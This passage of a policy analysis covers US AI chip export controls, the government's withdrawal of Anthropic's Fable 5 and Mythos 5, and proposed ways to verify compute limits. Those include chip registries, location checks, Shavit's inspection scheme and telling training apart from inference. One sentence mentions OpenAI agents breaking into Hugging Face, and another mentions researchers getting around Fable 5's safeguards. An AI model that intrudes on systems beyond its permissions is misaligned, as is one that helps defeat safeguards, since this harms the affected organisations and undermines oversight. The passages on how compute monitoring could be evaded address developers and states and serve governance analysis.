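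The rule behind the H200 decision is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence, but only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory as it generates text. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000, so BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for that chip.

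The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale and that shipments to China will total no more than half of those to the United States. An American laboratory tests a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company could more easily get a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

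BIS approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional figures in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If they were all as fast as an H100, they would provide about half as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That figure counts approvals rather than deliveries, and Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in mid-September that the licensed chips were still not shipping. At least some H200s arrived later. Reuters found that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought some in October despite being on an American blacklist.

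#### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the rule that closed most of this gap on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked buildings.

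Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, the rate assumed for compute ceilings, they would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute from a single unlicensed site to train a mid-sized model, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

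The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that only run tools for recommending products or content are exempt if the exporter files a report. The text calls these tools "SI tools", for super intelligence, because the administration now uses that term for AI in general. The bill to ban superintelligence uses the term in a different sense.

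Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting computing capacity was a service and did not count as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law extending its powers to remote access. Congress has not passed one, which suggests that the existing statute may not give BIS those powers.

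### What the controls have changed in China

The shortage of chips shows most clearly in the size of China's data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

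Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage from other sources. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that, by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling. If the forecast is roughly right, renting, which was legal, would supply over four times as much compute as smuggling. The new rule should reduce the rented share, though some demand may move to smugglers.

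The scale of smuggling is hard to estimate, and cases are slow to prosecute. American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, was diverting some to China. They did not put the company on a trade blacklist until November 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the controls depend on someone being able to check where chips go and who uses them after a sale, but provide no way to do so.

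The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in data centres. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind. If their only disadvantage were having 7% of the compute, they would need to become 14 times as efficient to catch up, which would take about 29 months if efficiency tripled each year and 15 months if it grew ninefold each year. The comparison is crude because it compares one site with another and ignores rented chips, distillation and the methods that Chinese companies learn from American ones. But it shows that a government can keep a rival's data centres small without keeping its models equally far behind.

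A single training run also needs relatively few chips. At the same assumed speed, 10,000 H100s could do all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in four weeks. The controls probably do more to limit experiments and inference, which use far more chips year-round. Huawei is beginning to help with inference. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. This does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training a frontier model.

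Nobody can say how much of China's lag the controls caused. Chinese chipmakers were behind before October 2022, and American companies spend far more on data centres. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips, so low sales do not always reflect American policy. Critics likewise can't attribute all of Huawei's progress to the controls, since Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry. Estimating the controls' effect would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, and four years of changing rules have made that harder to work out.

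### Controls on models

#### The attempt to control weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, on the export control list. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule covered only closed weights, those the developer has not published. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and many allied countries were exempt. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

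A control on weights makes sense for addressing theft and transfers to foreign data centres, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. But the threshold would have become outdated. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so the company could have exported their weights freely.

#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use it for hacking. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

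The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. The order restricted development as well as sales, because Anthropic's staff use its models to build the next ones.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. A White House official called it "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports another official's complaint that the company had responded recklessly to the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. If they were right, withdrawing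 the models did little to protect anyone.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the government had to give way because similar models were still available. But the government got concessions first, so officials may see the episode as a success.

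#### A licensing system in practice

Developers do not legally need permission to release a model in the United States. Trump's executive order on voluntary sharing, issued ten days before the shutdown, disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and companies deciding whether to refuse such a request now know what happened to Anthropic.

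An ordinary licensing law states who must apply, what they must prove and how they can appeal. The administration had not published its framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models but calls this version arbitrary, because the government acted after release and without agreed tests or thresholds. The government's motives were harder to judge because it had other disputes with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court over the label.

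Export law is also poorly suited to controlling remote access to chips and models. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States while people around the world use them through the cloud, so it is unclear what has been exported. The November chip rule raises the same problem, because a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia never receives the chip. In both cases the government has stretched a law about moving goods and information to cover a service. Congress could fix this by writing a law for such services, with public criteria and a right of appeal.

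### Are export controls safety regulation?

Export controls limit who can train a large model, but they don't set safety requirements for the training. The January 2026 rule sets conditions on chip supply, chip testing and the screening of remote users, but none on testing the models that buyers train. If a Chinese company gets a licence, only Chinese law limits how recklessly it can train. An American company training in the United States needs no export licence, so the chip rules would not have affected the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

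Defenders of the controls can argue that who trains a model affects how safe it is. Fewer developers at the frontier are easier to supervise, and a longer American lead gives American companies more room to slow down. The first argument depends on someone supervising those developers, and the second on the companies slowing down. If American companies race each other just as hard with a 12-month lead as with a 6-month one, the controls have changed the balance of power without making any model safer.

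The controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calling the November rule "economic coercion". China has so far not retaliated, and later that month it extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It could end that pause if relations worsen.

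#### Chips in exchange for safety rules

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using export controls to promote safety. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import large quantities of the best AI chips only if an international agency had certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. A country that fell short could regain access by improving its rules.

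The scheme would start with a registry of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to set it up. Random audits would follow, then security features built into the chips, and finally members would withhold chips from countries outside the system. He estimates that the scheme would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected. Buyers could not easily stockpile the covered chips.

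Critics would call the agreement unfair, because the United Arab Emirates might have to adopt safety rules to buy chips from the United States, which has no federal law requiring its own developers to follow such rules. American negotiators would be in a much stronger position if Congress passed such a law first. China is a harder case, because Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies, and China might refuse inspections even if it could join.

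The most serious objection is that withholding chips encourages other countries to make their own. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other business figures close to Trump make this argument against strict controls in general, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). They say selling China good chips weakens its incentive to learn to make them. Their opponents reply that those chips would help China build leading models now. Belfield answers that the incentive already exists under current controls, and that in 2024 most experts thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away.

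His answer is weaker now that DeepSeek uses Huawei chips to serve its customers, although Huawei's low output suggests that China is still some way from self-sufficiency. Conditional access should encourage rival suppliers less than a ban does, because adopting safety rules costs a country less than building its own chip industry. But that works only if buyers trust the offer. Chinese companies have seen Washington block the H20 and then allow it, approve the H200, and restrict rented chips ten months later. After that, even a company willing to meet every safety condition would have good reason to want a second supplier.

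## How compliance could be checked

Belfield's agreement, like any treaty with a compute ceiling, would need an agency that could tell what each country's chips had trained. No such agency exists. Ansari found that the approaches of the EU, the UK and President Biden's 2023 order included no independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures or find undeclared training runs. Regulators could use several other sources of evidence, but most show either how much hardware exists or what it did, not both.

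| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses | Trade secrets it exposes | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Runs the developer declares | Undeclared runs, false figures | Few | Yes, by law in the EU and California |
| Cloud and data-centre records | Large jobs on rented chips | Developers' own hardware, jobs split between providers | Who computes how much, but not their code | Yes for billing, but with no general duty to report |
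| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | What the chips do, chips sold before it began | The size of each company's stock | Only partial private databases |
| Audit of training records | Data, methods and compute in declared runs | Runs missing from the records | Many, unless the auditor works in a sealed system | In part, mostly voluntary |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects, false reports | Small or loyal teams | Whatever the person discloses | Yes, with legal protection in some states |
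| Inspections | Number and type of chips, tampering | Past use, if the chips kept no logs | Some, mainly hardware and layout | Some checks on exported chips, but no AI treaty |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, what the chips do | Almost none | Yes |
| Functions built into chips | Location, and perhaps the amount and kind of computing | Older chips | Depends on the design | Location software on some chips |

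### Reports, cloud records and registries

A regulator that knows how many chips a company has can check whether its reports are plausible. Suppose a developer with 50,000 H100s reports training runs that total 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, the hardware could have performed:

50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The reports account for about a third of that compute. The company may have used the rest for customers and experiments, but that remainder would also be enough for an undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's proposed quarterly reports would require the company to explain the difference, but the explanation would still come from the company itself.

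Cloud providers have better evidence because they already record each customer's chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. These records show the size of a job without revealing its code. Biden's order, since revoked, required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. But the records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and each provider sees only its own part of a job. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, the same training could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Providers could detect this only by sharing information about their customers, which many customers would dislike.

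A chip registry would cover both owned and rented hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers could find more.

New chips are easier to track. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories able to make suitable chips. Monitors could count the chips there and record each transfer until the final owner registers them. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also suggests that small buyers rent chips, with limits on selling to them directly. This would keep the hardware in fewer buildings but make universities and start-ups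 more dependent on large cloud companies. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would depend on chip tracking.

### Audits, whistleblowers and inspections

An auditor with access to training records can check the data, the reward code and the amount of reinforcement learning, which a chip count does not reveal. Ansari describes a proposed four-level scale of audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits, tests that take hardware apart and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers say this level is not yet feasible. Illinois's audits will be much more modest and will check whether a developer followed its own framework.

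Auditors start from the records a company keeps, so an employee may be the only person who can reveal that some are missing. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, they could receive 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The government would have to start investigating a credible report within 60 days. The bill doesn't cover forbidden training, so a legislature would need to create a separate reward for reporting it. Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as AI agents do more research, because a secret project with five employees and thousands of agents has only five people who might report it.

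Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and look for tampering, but they can't tell what the chips did earlier unless the chips kept a record. Ansari rates inspections as ready to use, since they need trained staff more than new technology. Governments may still refuse them at military data centres, although Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Shavit suggests taking selected servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral site so that foreign inspectors never enter the data centre.

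### What satellites and electricity records can find

*How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten's July assessment, examines how small a data centre can be before enforcement stops working. They compared eight proposals and sorted the measures into three groups: those that keep known chips within the rules, those that bring new chips under control, and those that find hidden sites. They consider the first two tasks manageable, because in the worst case governments could cut the power to known data centres or halt production at the few factories that matter. Finding hidden sites gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

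A site with 10,000 H100s stands out in satellite images because it draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four smaller ones.

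Electricity records have similar limits. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have constant loads too. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A foreign inspector would also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, whereas satellites can be used without anyone's permission.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, and that around a million chips may have no identifiable owner. They did not assess legal or political obstacles, such as a country refusing to cooperate.

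A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Satellites could therefore help a lot to enforce a high ceiling on training compute but would do little to enforce a low one.

### Functions built into chips

#### Location checks

Many newer chips can prove their identity cryptographically, which makes it possible to check where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

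**maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have been busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

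Nvidia has started to require something similar. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia describes a read-only program that collects data such as power use, temperature and errors. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also verify that nobody has altered the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a deadline nor the exact method for checking location, and that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it remotely.

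Congress may soon require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Reports disagree about what that version required. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepted some existing business practices as security measures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from a House committee that supports the bill, says it made location verification mandatory.

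The Senate later added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final version. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Since either mechanism would satisfy that wording, companies may be able to comply without a location check in the chip itself. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

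The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its products contain back doors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do, and it has published the source code of its monitoring program so that customers can see what the program collects.

#### Counting and limiting what a chip does

Other proposed functions would count a chip's operations, or stop the chip unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. One design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that such small circuits leave too little room for protection against tampering. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner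 trying to cheat could interfere with them more easily.

For his April assessment of these ideas, Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 and grouped the proposals into 20 mechanisms. He rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. He did not test any hardware, so a company with unpublished prototypes could be further ahead than the ratings suggest.

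Cloud records, inspections and rough power monitoring were assessed as deployable, and location software as close to ready. On-chip counting, cryptographic proof of what a chip trained, and built-in off-switches still need research, and a treaty between rivals would need these three functions most. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work started in January 2027, it would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, other countries may be able to make comparable chips without these functions.

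Ansari argues that the protections need not be perfect, since for a company, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A government with specialised laboratories could defeat the protections on a few chips, but doing this to thousands one at a time would be impractical and leave traces for inspectors. He worries more about a government inserting a flaw during design or manufacture that affects a whole production run. Off-switches also raise a political problem that better engineering can't solve, because countries that import chips would have to trust whoever controlled the switch.

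### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit combines a registry, chip functions, records and inspections so that a developer can prove what it trained without handing over its secrets.

1. Governments register every specialised AI chip and its owner.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's parameters in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the firmware saves a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. If the timing were predictable, a developer could swap in harmless parameters just beforehand.
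3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, the random starting point and saved versions of the model along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that created those parameters. At first it gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version of events.
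6. Both sides use a cluster that they trust and that has no outside connection. There they repeat short parts of the training, from one saved version of the model to the next, and check that the results nearly match.
7. Software on the same cluster checks the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data or the model.

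The number of inspections depends on how large a share of the chips the forbidden run used. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spends a year on a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. At Shavit's assumed speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run occupies about 314 chips, or 0.31% of the total. Allowing for chips that happened to save no snapshot, each inspection has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip:

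**inspections = ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − 0.003) ≈ 770 a year**

For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections would be enough, because the run would use far more of the chips. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show that the run broke it.

In 2023 Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Enforcing a lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by the same method would take about 1.5 million inspections a year if all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were as fast as an H100. That would require about 1,500 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector.

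#### Assumptions and progress since 2023

The scheme assumes that dangerous models need large runs on specialised chips, that governments know where nearly all those chips are, and that the firmware's logs are accurate. Shavit was already concerned about the hundreds of thousands of chips sold without the necessary security features. Millions of chips are now in use, and replacing them would take years. Some chips would also need exemptions, because the same hardware runs climate models and nobody had a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training.

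The largest gap is in step 6, because nobody has proved that a developer could not forge a transcript that passes the test. A government might be willing to spend twice the cost of the original training on a good forgery. Having developers commit to their data before training starts would make forgery harder, but it is not clear that this would work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of the data during training.

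Later in 2023, Shavit and two colleagues tested ways to verify a language model's training data and caught all the forgeries known from earlier research. Ansari still found in April 2026 that the method needed more research and had no working prototype that regulators could use. Nvidia's firmware check supplies one component, since it can show that a chip is running approved software. But Fleet Intelligence collects data about the machine and does not save model parameters, so it cannot connect a chip to a particular training run.

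### Is the cluster serving customers or training?

Suppose the owner of 10,000 H100s says that they only serve customers, using a model with 50 billion active parameters. To check this, an inspector could look at four kinds of evidence:

- **Network traffic.** In ordinary training, chips across the whole cluster exchange corrections after every step. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a full copy of the model and work independently.
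- **Power.** A large training run draws high, steady power for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. A company may fill the quiet hours with other work, though.
- **Parameters.** Training changes them and inference does not, so hashes taken a week apart should match unless the company has updated the model.
- **Customer records.** The number of tokens sold should roughly explain how busy the chips were.

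Customer records are less conclusive than they seem. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so if the company sold 20 trillion tokens in a month, inference took:

2 × (50 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 8% of what the cluster could do at peak speed, but low utilization is normal for inference because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The cluster could have served these customers at 10% of peak speed for four-fifths of the month and trained a model at 40% for the rest. The training would then have used another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice MIRI's ceiling, without any discrepancy in the sales figures.

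Software can combine these signals. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Even without such attempts, there would be many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 clusters were secretly training AI, and the software misclassified 5% of those clusters and 5% of the rest, it would flag about 59 clusters, of which only 9 or 10 would be training AI. That is accurate enough for choosing where to send inspectors but not for accusing a country of breaking a treaty.

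#### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

When a model generates its practice attempts for reinforcement learning, it is doing inference. A developer can run this part on one cluster and send the results to another, which updates the parameters. If the 20 trillion tokens in the example were practice attempts instead of answers to customers, the usual count of 10 operations per active parameter for each token gives:

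10 × (50 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 10²⁵ FLOP

The inspected cluster would have done only a fifth of this and would never have calculated an update. Its network traffic would look like ordinary inference. Its parameters would change whenever it received a new version of the model, but that also happens when a company updates a model it serves to customers.

An inspector would therefore need to know where the text went. If it went to another of the company's clusters, it was probably training data. This test is also imperfect, because a company may later train on its customers' conversations, and the same computation can then both serve customers and produce training data. A rule could avoid the distinction by counting all the computing that contributes to a model, as the EU already does for private synthetic data, but an auditor would then need records that connect the clusters.

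Monitoring inference would be a much larger task. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. In *Beyond Training*, a companion assessment from September, Ansari (2026) rated 20 tools for governing models in use. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a government determined to misuse a model it runs itself. If rivals could not agree on what their chips were doing, Barnett's last resort is for them to switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be reliable, but everyone would also lose the chips' legitimate uses.

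### Training spread over many small sites

Most of these tools work best when training happens in a few very large buildings. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) warns that training may not stay this concentrated. If developers can train a dangerous model across many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring, a limit on total compute becomes very hard to enforce, even though the run still needs just as many operations.

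Ordinary training needs fast connections because it shares updates constantly, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer before sharing its results. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained by groups on several continents that synchronised only about every 38 minutes. Training it on about 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the standard formula, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The researchers Ansari cites consider it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

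If each site had 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered, and communication took no time, a six-month training run would need about 100 sites to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 1,000 to reach 10²⁶. Each extra site adds staff, purchases and internet traffic that might expose the project, so for now distributed training threatens a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP much more than one of 10²⁶.

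Barnett discusses several responses:

- **Limit the memory of unmonitored clusters.** Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters while training it. A quarter of that memory would allow only about 20 billion. Developers could still train small models this way, and more economical methods would weaken the limit.
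- **Monitor smaller clusters.** This would bring more of the sites under supervision, but inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary businesses and laboratories.
- **Have internet providers look for suspicious traffic.** Regular large transfers between the same sites might reveal a shared run, but skilled operators could disguise them, and the providers would have to watch a lot of innocent traffic.
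- **Use intelligence agencies.** They could look for the people and money behind a project as well as its chips, but might be unwilling to show a treaty partner how they found it.

Barnett would also restrict research on distributed training, as MIRI's draft agreement does. The restriction would have to come early, because companies and academics keep publishing better methods, and he thinks their spread is hard to reverse. But cloud companies have an ordinary use for these methods, which let them train across data centres when no single site has enough power. A memory limit would interfere less with that work, and a regulator could check it from a chip's specifications without knowing what anyone was training.
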